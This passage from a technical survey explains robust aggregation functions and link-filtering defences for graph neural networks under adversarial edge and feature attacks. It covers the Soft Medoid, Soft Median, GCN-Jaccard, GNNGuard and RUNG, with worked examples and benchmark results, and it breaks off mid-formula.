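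Treating each feature separately has a drawback. The coordinate-wise median of $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ is $(0,0,0)$, which resembles none of them. The medoid avoids this by choosing one of the input vectors, the one with the smallest total distance to all the others:

$$t_{\text{medoid}}(X) = \arg\min_{y\in X}\sum_{j=1}^n\|x_j-y\|.$$

In case B, the total distance is 9.4 for the value 1.0, 10.0 for the value 0.8 and 45.2 for the value 10, so the medoid is 1.0. The medoid also has a breakdown point of one half.

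The medoid has two disadvantages in a neural network. It discards every vector but one, which loses the noise reduction that makes averaging useful. It also passes a training signal only to the chosen vector, so the network learns nothing from the other neighbours in that step.

### The Soft Medoid

Geisler and colleagues removed both disadvantages by turning the choice of a single vector into a weighted average. In the Soft Medoid, vectors close to the rest get large weights and remote ones get almost none:

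$$t_{\text{SM}}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^n s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_i\|\big)}{\sum_{q}\exp\!\big(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_q\|\big)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how steeply the weights fall with distance. As $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the vector with the smallest total distance, which gives the medoid. As $T$ grows without limit, the weights become equal, which gives the mean.

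The table works through case B with $T=1$.

| Value | Total distance to the others | Weight |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 10.0 | 0.131 |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 0.196 |
| 1.0 ($v$ itself) | 9.4 | 0.239 |
| 1.0 | 9.4 | 0.239 |
| 1.1 | 9.6 | 0.196 |
| 10 | 45.2 | less than $10^{-16}$ |

The result is 0.97, close to the plain average of the five clean values (0.96), so the Soft Medoid has in effect dropped the outlier and averaged the rest. With $T=50$, the outlier has 9% of the weight and the result rises to 1.77.

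A GCN does not weight its neighbours equally, so the Soft Medoid also needs a weighted form. Let $a_j$ be the weight of neighbour $j$ in the matrix $\hat A$. Then

$$t_{\text{WSM}}(X,a) = c\sum_i s_i a_i x_i, \qquad s_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac1T\sum_j a_j\|x_j-x_i\|\Big), \qquad c=\frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_j s_j a_j}.$$

The link weights inside the exponential determine which vectors count as central, and those outside it make the formula reduce to the GCN's weighted sum when $T$ is very large. The factor $c$ keeps the overall size of the output the same as in a GCN. With equal weights of 1/6, the distances inside the exponential shrink by a factor of six, so $T=1$ in the worked example corresponds to about $T=0.17$ here.

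The network applies this function after multiplying by its weight matrix, so in the experiments the first layer compares vectors of 64 learned numbers instead of long, mostly empty word lists.

### Why every finite temperature gives the same breakdown point

Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of $\lfloor(n+1)/2\rfloor/n$ for every finite $T$, the same as the exact medoid. This is surprising because the Soft Medoid is almost indistinguishable from the mean when $T$ is very large.

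A simplified case shows the reason. Suppose that $c$ clean vectors all lie at zero and that $m$ corrupt ones all lie at distance $p$. Identical corrupt vectors are the attacker's best choice, because any distance between them would raise their own totals. A corrupt vector has the total distance $cp$ and a clean one has $mp$. The ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{s_{\text{corrupt}}}{s_{\text{clean}}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-m)\,p}{T}\right).$$

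If most vectors are clean, $c-m$ is positive and the ratio shrinks exponentially as $p$ grows. A corrupt vector contributes its weight times $p$, and this product eventually falls because the weight shrinks exponentially while $p$ grows only linearly. The temperature only determines how far away the corrupt vectors must be before this happens. If $c=m$, the ratio is 1 at every distance and the result is $p/2$, which grows without bound as $p$ increases.

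The most damaging outlier is therefore at a moderate distance. With one corrupt vector among six, the simplified formula gives a maximum shift of about $0.017T$, which occurs when that vector lies roughly $0.27T$ from the others. With two corrupt vectors, the maximum is about $0.079T$, and with three it is unlimited. At $T=1$, the first two shifts are negligible. At $T=50$, they are 0.9 and 3.9, so two models with the same breakdown point can differ greatly in practice.

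The weighted version requires the corrupt vectors to have less total weight than the clean ones. An attacker can exploit this in a GCN, which gives more weight to neighbours with few links. Suppose a node has three neighbours with 100 links each, and an attacker links it to two nodes that have three links each after the attack. The four clean vectors, including the node's own, have a total weight of 0.29, while the two corrupt ones have 0.41, so the protection fails even though the corrupt vectors are in the minority.

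### Certified robustness on Cora ML

Testing particular attacks cannot rule out a better one, so Geisler and colleagues relied mainly on certificates from randomised smoothing. This method makes thousands of randomly changed copies of a graph and gives each node the class that the model predicts for it most often. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no set of changes to the graph up to a certain size can change the result. The guarantee holds with high probability, and it covers the majority vote, not a single prediction on the original graph.

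They used 10,000 random copies. To certify against added links, they inserted each missing link with a probability of 0.001. On Cora ML, this adds about 2.8 random links per node to an average of 5.7 real ones, so a model must tolerate some false neighbours to reach a clear majority.

The accumulated certificate adds up the share of nodes that stay correct under any one change, any two changes, and so on. For added links, it equals the average number of additions a node can provably withstand, counting misclassified nodes as zero. The table also shows deleted links and changed features. The feature score adds up combinations of added and deleted words, so it is comparable only within its own column. Diffusion, which most of these models use, gives each node more neighbours to aggregate.

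| Model | Added links | Deleted links | Changed features | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCN | 0.21 | 4.42 | 5.73 | 82.3 |
| GCN with diffusion | 0.20 | 4.33 | 5.80 | 83.5 |
| APPNP | 0.39 | 4.61 | 5.57 | 84.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median, diffusion | 0.32 | 4.61 | 4.66 | 80.1 |
| Medoid, diffusion | 0.51 | 4.62 | 1.98 | 72.4 |
| Soft Medoid, diffusion, $T=1$ | 0.52 | 4.71 | 5.07 | 82.3 |
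| Soft Medoid, diffusion, $T=0.5$ | 0.60 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 79.5 |
| Soft Medoid, diffusion, $T=0.2$ | 0.66 | 4.91 | 2.90 | 77.0 |

At $T=0.2$, the certificate for added links is 0.66, about three times the GCN's 0.21, but accuracy falls from 82.3% to 77.0%. At $T=1$, accuracy equals the GCN's and the certificate is still 0.52. Below about $T=0.2$, robustness declines again, probably because the function then uses almost none of the neighbours. The exact medoid does worse on every measure in the table than the Soft Medoid with $T=1$ or lower.

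Even the best model provably withstands less than one added link per node on average. APPNP, which has no robust aggregation, reaches 0.39 with the highest accuracy in the table, so a residual connection and more rounds of averaging can provide a good part of the improvement. Deletions are less of a problem, since an ordinary GCN withstands more than four per node, in line with the single-link experiment on Cora.

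Geisler and colleagues also ran attacks that they had computed on an ordinary GCN. When a gradient-based attack changed 10% of Cora ML's links after training, the Soft Medoid at $T=0.2$ reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the GCN. With 25% of links changed, the accuracies were 71.9% and 61.9%. Without an attack, the Soft Medoid was about five points less accurate than the GCN. Under a poisoning attack on 25% of links, it reached 47.4%, compared with 38.3% for the GCN and a slightly higher 49.6% for a defence that simplifies the adjacency matrix before training.

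### Why nodes with few neighbours needed diffusion first

Many nodes in real graphs have only two or three neighbours. With so few vectors to compare, a robust function can hardly separate false vectors from true ones. One or two false links can be enough to reach the breakdown point.

Geisler and colleagues therefore used graph diffusion, which replaces the links with a denser set weighted by personalised PageRank, the random walk behind APPNP. Each node then aggregates the vectors of the nodes that a random walk from it visits most, up to 64 on Cora ML, instead of only those of its direct neighbours. With diffusion, the Soft Medoid improved the certificates of low-degree nodes by up to eight times compared with a GCN.

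Diffusion alone did not help, as the first two rows of the table show. A walker that crosses a false link continues into the part of the graph beyond it, so diffusion spreads the influence of false links as well as genuine ones. It helps the Soft Medoid by providing more vectors for locating the majority.

### More robust to links, less robust to features

As the temperature falls, the table's scores for deleted links rise and its scores for changed features fall. At $T=0.2$, the Soft Medoid scores higher than the GCN for deleted links but about half as high for changed features (2.90 against 5.73). The exact medoid's score for changed features is lower still, at 1.98. Geisler and colleagues describe this trade-off as very consistent across methods.

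This is probably because the two tests involve different kinds of error. A false link adds one vector that is far from the others, and a robust function can discard it. The feature test changes random words at every node, so every vector is slightly wrong and there is no majority of clean vectors. Averaging helps here because independent errors partly cancel. A medoid returns one vector with all its errors, and a Soft Medoid at a low temperature relies on only a few vectors. A small change can also alter which vector is most central.

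One exception to this pattern is Citeseer, where the Soft Medoid at $T=1$ did better than a GCN for both added links (0.32 compared with 0.11) and features (4.93 compared with 4.43). But diffusion without the Soft Medoid scored 5.21 for features, so adding the Soft Medoid still reduced feature robustness.

A variant made for feature attacks uses $T=10$ and leaves the link weights out of the final average, so all the nodes that diffusion selects count almost equally. On Cora ML, its feature score rose to 7.15, the best of any model tested, but its certificate for added links fell to 0.10, half that of a GCN. No single temperature is therefore best against both feature and link attacks.

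### The running cost and the Soft Median

The Soft Medoid needs the distance between every pair of vectors in a neighbourhood. For a node with $d$ neighbours, the computation grows with $(d+1)^2$, which is impractical for nodes with very many neighbours. Geisler and colleagues therefore keep only the $k$ neighbours with the largest weights, which limits the computation for $n$ nodes to the order of $nk^2$. On a consumer graphics card, one pass of training on Cora ML took 41 milliseconds with the Soft Medoid and 5 milliseconds with a GCN. With diffusion, these times rose to 211 and 7 milliseconds.

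Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, introduced a cheaper successor called the Soft Median. It first computes the coordinate-wise median $\bar x$ and then weights each vector by its distance from that single point:

$$t_{\text{SMed}}(X) = \sum_i s_i x_i, \qquad s_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\bar x-x_i\|}{T\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $d$ is now the number of coordinates. A neighbourhood of 64 vectors requires 64 distances instead of 2,016, so the cost grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. In case B with $T=1$, the result is 0.96.

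The breakdown point is again one half. As long as most vectors are clean, every coordinate of $\bar x$ stays within the range of the clean values, so a very distant vector is also far from $\bar x$ and its weight shrinks exponentially with that distance. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, the Soft Median is an average of whole vectors and passes a training signal to all of them.

The Soft Median needs fewer computing resources than the Soft Medoid and was nearly as robust. In a transfer attack on 10% of Cora ML's links, a GCN fell from 82.7% to 64.5% accuracy, the Soft Median from 82.4% to 75.2% and the Soft Medoid from 81.9% to 76.1%. The Soft Median also matched the best earlier certificate for added links, 0.66, with an accuracy of 83.3%. The Soft Medoid's loss of accuracy at $T=0.2$ was therefore avoidable.

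The lower computational requirements matter most on large graphs. The Soft Median runs on a citation graph of 111 million papers when combined with PPRGo, a model that aggregates only once, over the nodes with the highest personalised PageRank.

The advantage over an average is infinite in theory but modest in practice. When an attack changed 25% of the links, the error in the network's internal vectors was only about 20% smaller with the Soft Median than with a GCN's weighted sum. Geisler and colleagues warn that a high breakdown point does not prove robustness against attacks and can give a false sense of security, and they stress the importance of testing robustness with adaptive attacks.

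### Learning the aggregation function

The median and its relatives decide in advance that extreme values deserve little weight. Zhu and Lan (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation*, let the network learn how to treat them. For each feature, their ExpectileGCN computes an expectile, the value $u$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j} a_j\,\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{x_j\le u\}\big|\,(x_j-u)^2,$$

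where $\mathbf 1\{x_j\le u\}$ is 1 if $x_j$ is at most $u$ and 0 otherwise. Squared distances to values above $u$ count with weight $\tau$, and distances to values below it with weight $1-\tau$. At $\tau=0.5$ the expectile is the mean. Lower settings move it towards the smallest value and higher ones towards the largest. Each layer learns its own $\tau$ along with its other weights.

The solution has no simple formula, because the weights depend on $u$. The network starts from the mean, computes the weights, takes the weighted average and repeats this three times. The weights follow a smooth curve instead of jumping from $1-\tau$ to $\tau$. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes and links.

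An expectile has the same low breakdown point as the mean because its penalty is still a squared distance. In case B, $\tau=0.1$ gives 1.16, much better than the mean's 2.47, but moving the outlier from 10 to 100 raises the expectile to 3.11, and it keeps rising without limit as the outlier grows. An expectile also protects in only one direction. If the bad value is −8 instead of 10, the mean is −0.53 and the expectile with $\tau=0.1$ is −4.8, so an attacker who knows $\tau$ would choose the unprotected side.

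ExpectileGCN still performs well under random corruption. Zhu and Lan added Gaussian noise to every feature of every node, deleted up to 60% of the links within classes and added false links between classes, up to 60% of the original number. Over 13 datasets and 32 settings, ExpectileGCN had an average rank of 1.9 among six models. JacobiConv, which learns its own frequency filter, came second with 2.5, while the coordinate-wise median had 3.8 and the GCN 4.8. Functions that use all the values have an advantage when every node is noisy, which may partly explain the median's worse rank. The test included no deliberate attacks and left out the Soft Medoid.

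On clean data, ExpectileGCN also had the best average rank of nine models, 3.0, compared with 4.4 for the median and 7.2 for the Soft Medoid. The Soft Medoid was the most accurate model on Citeseer and within two percentage points of ExpectileGCN on Cora and PubMed, but on Texas, where most links join different classes, it reached 49.7% compared with ExpectileGCN's 82.7%.

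## Reducing the weight of links between dissimilar nodes

Link filtering compares the features of the two nodes that a link joins and reduces the link's weight if they are dissimilar. Because it compares only these two nodes, it can work even when most of a node's neighbours have corrupt features, whereas a median over the neighbourhood fails. In a citation graph, for example, it can filter out three false neighbours of a paper that has only one genuine neighbour, as long as the paper's own features are correct and resemble those of the genuine neighbour.

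### Deleting links between papers with no words in common

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined the links that several attacks had changed. The attacks tended to add links rather than remove them, and the new links mostly led to nodes with different features and labels. In one example from Cora-ML, Nettack targeted a paper with three neighbours. It removed a link to a similar paper and added links to two papers that had no words in common with the target.

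They first tested whether a GCN could learn to ignore such links by making the link weights trainable. For one attacked paper, an ordinary GCN predicted a wrong class with a confidence of 0.998, while the GCN with trainable weights predicted the right class with a confidence of 0.912. It had learned low weights for most of the links between dissimilar papers. But a separate weight for every link adds many parameters, so Wu and colleagues replaced the learned weights with a fixed rule, GCN-Jaccard. For two nodes $u$ and $v$, the rule uses the Jaccard similarity

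$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of words that both papers contain, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the words that only one of them contains. Two papers with 18 words each, four of them shared, have 32 different words between them and a similarity of 4/32, or 0.125. GCN-Jaccard deletes every link below a threshold before training. In the experiments, it deleted only links with a similarity of zero.

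The defence hardly affected accuracy on clean data, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Wu and colleagues then ran four attacks on 40 target nodes and retrained the GCN on each altered graph. The GCN classified at most 5% of the targets correctly without the defence, compared with 60% to 78% on Cora-ML and 78% to 83% on Citeseer with it.

These attacks were designed without considering the rule, which keeps a false link if its two nodes share even one word. If only one in ten of Cora's papers shares a word with the target, an attacker still has about 270 papers to choose from. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that successful adaptive attacks on GCN-Jaccard linked nodes of different classes just as often as attacks on an undefended GCN. A higher threshold would stop more of these links but would also delete genuine ones. The genuine link that Nettack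 removed in the Cora-ML example had a similarity of only 0.113.

### Recomputing the similarity in every layer

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, replace the single check before training with graded weights, which the network computes again in every layer. The similarity of two linked nodes is the cosine of the angle between their current vectors:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u\cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|_2\,\|h_v\|_2}.$$

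GNNGuard then divides each similarity by the total over the node's neighbours. If $n_u$ is the number of neighbours with a nonzero similarity to $u$, the weights are

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w\in N(u)} s_{uw}}\cdot\frac{n_u}{n_u+1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu}=\frac{1}{n_u+1}.$$

For example, suppose a node has four genuine neighbours with similarity 0.4 and one false neighbour with similarity 0.1. A plain average over the node and its neighbours gives each vector a weight of 0.167. GNNGuard gives each genuine neighbour a weight of 0.196 and the false one 0.049. If the false neighbour's similarity is zero, its weight is also zero, and the node and its four genuine neighbours each get 0.2.

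Small weights still let some false information through, so GNNGuard also prunes links. A learned function takes the two weights $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$, which differ because each node normalises over its own neighbours. If the output is below a threshold, GNNGuard sets $\alpha_{uv}$ to zero. The weight after pruning is $\hat\alpha_{uv}$.

Pruning many links at once can make training unstable, because consecutive layers then work on very different graphs. GNNGuard therefore has a memory that carries over part of the previous layer's weight:

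$$\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^{k}.$$

The network learns $\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.5$, a link that had weight 0.2 in the first layer and is pruned in the second still has a weight of 0.1.

Zhang and Zitnik give the example of a computer science paper on peer-to-peer networks, labelled as Internet technology. Nettack added four false citations linking it to papers on artificial intelligence, and a GNN retrained on the altered graph classified it as artificial intelligence. With GNNGuard, the same GNN classified it correctly at a confidence of 0.489, close to the 0.536 on the clean graph.

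In a larger test, Nettack poisoned the links of 40 targets, changing as many links at each target as the target had neighbours. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN classified correctly.

| Dataset | No defence | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 25.0 | 52.5 | 70.5 |
| Citeseer | 17.5 | 43.5 | 72.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 23.5 | 30.5 | 42.5 |

Pruning contributed much more to GNNGuard's accuracy than the memory did. On ogbn-arxiv, removing pruning lowered accuracy by 7 to 20.5 percentage points across five GNNs, while removing the memory lowered it by 1 to 4.5 points. The attack was not designed to get around GNNGuard, and later adaptive attacks removed most of its advantage.

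### How a penalty determines the weight of a link

GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard rely on rules of thumb for turning a similarity into a weight. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, instead derive the weight from a penalty on the difference across each link. Up to the scale of $\lambda$, their objective is

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\rho(y_{ij}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|f_i-f_i^{(0)}\|_2^2, \qquad y_{ij}=\|g_i-g_j\|_2,$$

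where $f_i$ is the vector of node $i$, $f_i^{(0)}$ is its value before smoothing and $\rho$ is the penalty. The second term acts as a residual connection. The difference $y_{ij}$ uses the scaled vectors $g_i=f_i/\sqrt{d_i}$, as Laplacian smoothing does.

The gradient of $\rho(y)$ shows how strongly a link pulls its two ends together. This pull has strength $\rho'(y)$ and acts along the difference between the two scaled vectors. Dividing the strength by the size of the difference gives the weight of the link:

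$$w(y) = \frac{\rho'(y)}{y}.$$

Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero for node $i$ then gives a weighted average of its neighbours and its own input:

$$f_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}f_j/\sqrt{d_id_j} + \lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_j w_{ij}/d_i + \lambda}.$$

Because the weights and the features depend on each other, the method alternates between computing the weights from the current features and computing the features from those weights.

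With the squared penalty $\rho(y)=y^2/2$, the derivative is $y$ and the weight is 1 for every link. The update becomes

$$F^{(k+1)} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\hat AF^{(k)} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}F^{(0)},$$

which is APPNP with $\alpha=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0$, it is the aggregation step of a GCN.

With the absolute penalty $\rho(y)=y$, the derivative is 1 and the weight is $1/y$, which falls as the difference grows but never reaches zero.

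The minimax concave penalty (MCP) levels off at a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases} y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y<\gamma,\\[2mm] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, the derivative is $1-y/\gamma$. Above it, the penalty is constant and the derivative is zero. The weight is therefore

$$w(y)=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac1y-\frac1\gamma\right),$$

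which cuts the link completely once the difference reaches $\gamma$. The table gives the weights for $\gamma=3$, together with the pull, which is the weight times the difference.

| Difference $y$ | Weight, squared | Weight, absolute | Weight, MCP | Pull, squared | Pull, absolute | Pull, MCP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
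| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under the squared penalty, a neighbour's pull on a node grows with the difference between their features. Under the absolute penalty, all neighbours have the same pull, and under MCP the pull weakens as the difference grows, until it reaches zero.

### Three defences that share the absolute penalty

Several seemingly different defences use the absolute penalty. TWIRLS uses it by default and finds the solution by recomputing the weights in each round, as described above. ElasticGNN adds a squared penalty and uses a different solver. Its weight is $1/y$ plus a constant, up to scale, so dissimilar neighbours keep more influence than under the absolute penalty alone. Without the squared penalty, its objective matches that of TWIRLS apart from the scaling by degree.

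The Soft Median only roughly fits this description. It approximates a coordinate-wise median, which minimises the sum of absolute differences from a node's neighbours. Its exponential weights fall much faster than $1/y$, but each false neighbour can still shift the median a little.

Hou and colleagues found that the three methods performed similarly under adaptive attacks and better than most other defences. They also found that attacks computed on one model with an absolute penalty worked especially well on other such models, which supports the idea that these models share a mechanism. TWIRLS was an exception, which they attribute to it having only one layer that reweights links and therefore not always reaching the solution of its objective.

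### Why many small pulls add up

The absolute penalty pulls the features of linked nodes together with the same strength however much they differ, which limits the damage from any single false link. But when several false links pull a node in the same direction, their effects add up. Hou and colleagues call the resulting error an estimation bias.

Suppose that node $v$ and its five neighbours have the clean values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and that an attacker links $v$ to further nodes with the value 10. For a single feature, the median minimises the total absolute difference. The median is 1.0 without false links, 1.05 with two, 1.15 with four and 1.2 with five. Changing the false neighbours' value from 10 to 100 would not change these medians, but each pair of added links moves the median further up through the clean values. Under MCP with $\gamma=3$, the false neighbours are too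 far away to have any effect, so an estimate that starts at 1.0 stays there.

Hou and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation with two features. They drew clean points from a bell-shaped distribution centred on $(0,0)$ with variance 1, and outliers from a narrower one centred on $(8,8)$. They estimated the centre of the clean points with each penalty when 15%, 30% and 45% of the points were outliers. The squared penalty gives the ordinary mean, which moved far towards the outliers. The estimate from the absolute penalty stayed closer to the true centre but moved further from it as the share of outliers rose. The MCP estimate remained close to the true centre throughout.

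The drift under the absolute penalty can be calculated for a single feature. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the points lies far above the rest, half of all points still lie below the median, and all of these are clean. The median is therefore the $0.5/(1-\epsilon)$ quantile of the clean values. If the clean values follow a normal distribution, the median lies 0.22 standard deviations from their centre with 15% outliers, 0.57 with 30% and 1.34 with 45%. Going from 30% to 45% outliers thus moves the median more than three times as far as going from none to 15%.

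The same pattern appeared in a GNN. Hou and colleagues summed the squared differences between the smoothed features on clean and attacked graphs. The total grew with the number of changed links under the absolute penalty but stayed close to zero under MCP.

However, MCP does not remove the influence of every false link. When $\gamma=3$, a false neighbour at distance 1 still has two thirds of its full influence. Adaptive attacks on the model with MCP therefore added links between nodes with smaller differences.

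The result of MCP also depends on where the calculation starts, because its penalty can have several local minima. When more than half of the points in the simulation were outliers, the estimate moved to the centre of the outliers. In a graph, the calculation can start from a node's own features, which are close to those of its genuine neighbours, so a clean node can sometimes withstand a majority of false links. In one test on Cora, a version with a small $\gamma$ of 0.5 reached more than 70% accuracy with an attack budget of 50% to 60% of the links, better than an MLP.

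### One round of RUNG

Hou and colleagues built MCP into a GNN called RUNG, short for Robust Unbiased Aggregation. Like AirGNN, it first passes each node's features through an MLP and then smooths the output for ten rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the scaled difference $y_{ij}$ for every link from the current vectors.
2. Convert each difference into a weight with $\max(0,\ 1/y_{ij}-1/\gamma)$.
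3. Replace each node's vector with the weighted average of its neighbours' vectors and its own MLP output.

A cut link gets a positive weight again in a later round if its two nodes move closer together because of their other neighbours.

RUNG divides each node's sum by that node's total weight, as in the formula for $f_i$ above, so no step size has to be chosen. Ordinary gradient descent would need one that suits both the graph and the changing weights. Hou and colleagues proved that the objective never rises from one round to the next. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and links, as it does for a GCN.

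RUNG's filter works better because there are no weight matrices between rounds. In a GCN, a weight matrix transforms the vectors after each round, so the nodes joined by a false link may differ greatly in the first layer but only slightly in the second. Hou and colleagues found that the correlation between successive layers in the differences between linked nodes was about four times lower in a GCN than in a model like APPNP. A GCN with MCP weights was also less robust than the standard RUNG. GNNGuard has the same problem inside a GCN, because it measures similarity again after each weight matrix.

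### The price of cutting links

A link between very different nodes may still be genuine. A paper on medical image analysis may cite a statistics paper that shares little of its vocabulary, and 19% of Cora's genuine links join papers of different classes. Removing every link whose difference exceeds a threshold deletes some of these links along with the false ones.

On clean data, RUNG with $\gamma=3$ scored 84.6% on Cora ML and 74.3% on Citeseer. The same model with the absolute penalty scored 85.8% and 75.5%, so cutting links lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on each dataset. A smaller $\gamma$ cuts more links, which improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. When attacks changed up to 10% of Cora's links, the best $\gamma$ was large enough that RUNG behaved much like the version with the absolute penalty. When they changed 20% to 40%, the best value was near 0.5. A defender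 who does not know how strong an attack will be therefore has to choose a compromise value of $\gamma$.

The threshold's effect also depends on node degree. The formula divides each vector by the square root of its node's degree, so a difference of 9 between two nodes of degree 4 counts as 4.5, and RUNG cuts the link if $\gamma=3$. Between two nodes of degree 100, the same difference counts as 0.9 and the link remains, so false links between high-degree nodes are harder to remove.

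The evidence is mixed on how much GNNGuard lowers accuracy on clean graphs. Zhang and Zitnik found that it barely changed accuracy. But *KCES* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop from 83.7% to 78.9% on Cora relative to an undefended GCN, and from 72.5% to 71.0% on Citeseer. GCN-Jaccard lost one point on Cora and gained half a point on Citeseer.

Filtering can also raise clean accuracy. On Flickr, a large social network, a GCN scored 56.2% without a defence, 74.0% with GCN-Jaccard and 74.3% with GNNGuard. Jia and colleagues suggest that Flickr contains many noisy or irrelevant links. The effect of filtering on accuracy therefore depends on how useful the graph's links between dissimilar nodes are. Filtering can reduce accuracy much more in graphs where nodes normally link to nodes of other classes.

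### Judging a link by more than one similarity

Two recent methods change how a defence decides which links are suspect. KCES, the method of Jia and colleagues, measures how much the whole graph changes when a link disappears. It first groups the nodes into clusters and uses these as provisional labels $y$. It then calculates a complexity score for the graph:

$$\text{GKC} = \frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{N}.$$

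Here $N$ is the number of nodes, and the matrix $H$ compares every pair of nodes after one round of aggregation. The score is low when nodes with similar aggregated features have the same provisional label, which makes the labels easier to learn. KCES recalculates the score without each link in turn and deletes the links whose removal changes it most.

On Cora, after an attack that changed 25% of the links, a GCN reached 53.1% accuracy without a defence, 70.8% with GNNGuard, 75.3% with GCN-Jaccard and 83.0% with KCES. The attack did not target KCES. One weakness of KCES is that it uses the size of the change and ignores its direction, so a very helpful link can also receive a high score. The share of links to delete also varies greatly. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues removed a quarter of Cora's links but three quarters of PubMed's.

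*GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two nodes joined by a link in three ways. It projects each node's features into three vectors, each meant to capture a different reason for a link, and calculates a cosine similarity for each. A neighbour can therefore fail one comparison and pass the others.

GJDNet also judges a similarity against what is usual for that neighbourhood. The reference value $\tau$ is the median if a few very low similarities pull the mean below it, and the mean otherwise. The filter keeps a neighbour only if

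$$|s_{uv}-\tau|<\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a node's similarities to its neighbours are 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.6. The mean is 0.32 and the median is 0.5, so $\tau$ is 0.5. With $\varepsilon=0.8$, the filter drops only the last neighbour. Unlike GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard, the filter also drops unusually similar neighbours, because attacks on graphs with heterophily tend to add links between similar nodes.

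When an attack had changed 5% of the links, removing GJDNet's filter lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 83.5% on Cora and from 59.3% to 51.2% on Wisconsin. But GJDNet switches the filter off at nodes with few neighbours, to avoid leaving them with none. On Cora, the filter worked best when applied only to nodes with at least seven neighbours. The average Cora node has about four, so most go unfiltered. Even where the filter applies, GJDNet excludes rejected neighbours only from the steps that refine each vector, and its final aggregation uses all the links again.

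### What happens to a node with corrupt features

A large difference between a node's features and a neighbour's can mean that the link is false, that the neighbour is corrupt or that the node itself is corrupt. Reducing the link's weight protects the node in the first two cases, but in the third it discards information that could have repaired the node.

In case A, $v$ has the corrupt value 10 and its neighbours have values around 1.0. Suppose every node has five neighbours, so the scaled difference is the unscaled difference divided by $\sqrt5$, and $\lambda=1/9$, which corresponds to $\alpha=0.1$ in APPNP. The first results column of the table shows the value $v$ settles at if its neighbours keep their clean values. The second shows the value a neighbour starting at 1.0 settles at if $v$ stays at 10 and the neighbour's other four links lead to nodes at 1.0.

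| Penalty on links | Corrupt node $v$ | Sound neighbour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Squared | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Absolute | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| MCP, $\gamma=3$ | 10 | 1.0 |

Under MCP, the scaled difference is about 4, so all five links are cut. This protects the neighbours, but the formula for $v$ now contains only its own input, so $v$ stays at 10. In RUNG, the prediction for such a node depends only on its corrupt features, as in an MLP. The absolute penalty protects the neighbours just as well here and also repairs $v$. MCP does better only when several false links pull in the same direction.

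Smaller errors do not cause this problem. If $v$ had the value 5, the scaled difference would be about 1.8, so the links would remain and $v$ would return to 1.0. The links no longer correct $v$ once it is about 6.7 away from its neighbours. An attacker who changes features therefore gains by making the error large, whereas clipping limits the effect of large errors.

GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard can isolate a corrupt node in the same way. In GNNGuard, a node's weight for its own vector is $1/(n_u+1)$, which rises to 1 when none of its neighbours has any similarity to it. GCN-Jaccard deletes all of a paper's links if an attacker removes every word the paper shares with its neighbours. For a neighbour with a similarity of 0.125, this could mean removing only four words. The attacks in the GNNGuard and RUNG experiments targeted links or added new nodes, so the results do not measure the effect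 of this isolation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that KCES does not address feature attacks either.

AirGNN does the opposite, squaring the penalty on links but not the penalty on changes to a node's input. In the small graph where $v$'s neighbours have no other links, AirGNN corrects most of the error at $v$ but also alters the neighbours' values in the early rounds. RUNG with $\gamma=3$ would leave the neighbour at 1.0 and $v$ at 10.

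## When the neighbours are corrupted too

Clipping, gap-filling and medians all use a node's neighbours as evidence of what its features should be, so they assume that corrupt nodes are a minority in each neighbourhood, not only in the graph as a whole. Even if only 1% of a citation network is corrupt, a paper's only two neighbours can both be corrupt. A median breaks down once half of its inputs are corrupt, and an average can fail well before that.

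### The chance of a corrupt majority

Suppose that each node is corrupt with probability $\epsilon$, independently of all the others. The chance that most of a node's $k$ neighbours are corrupt is then

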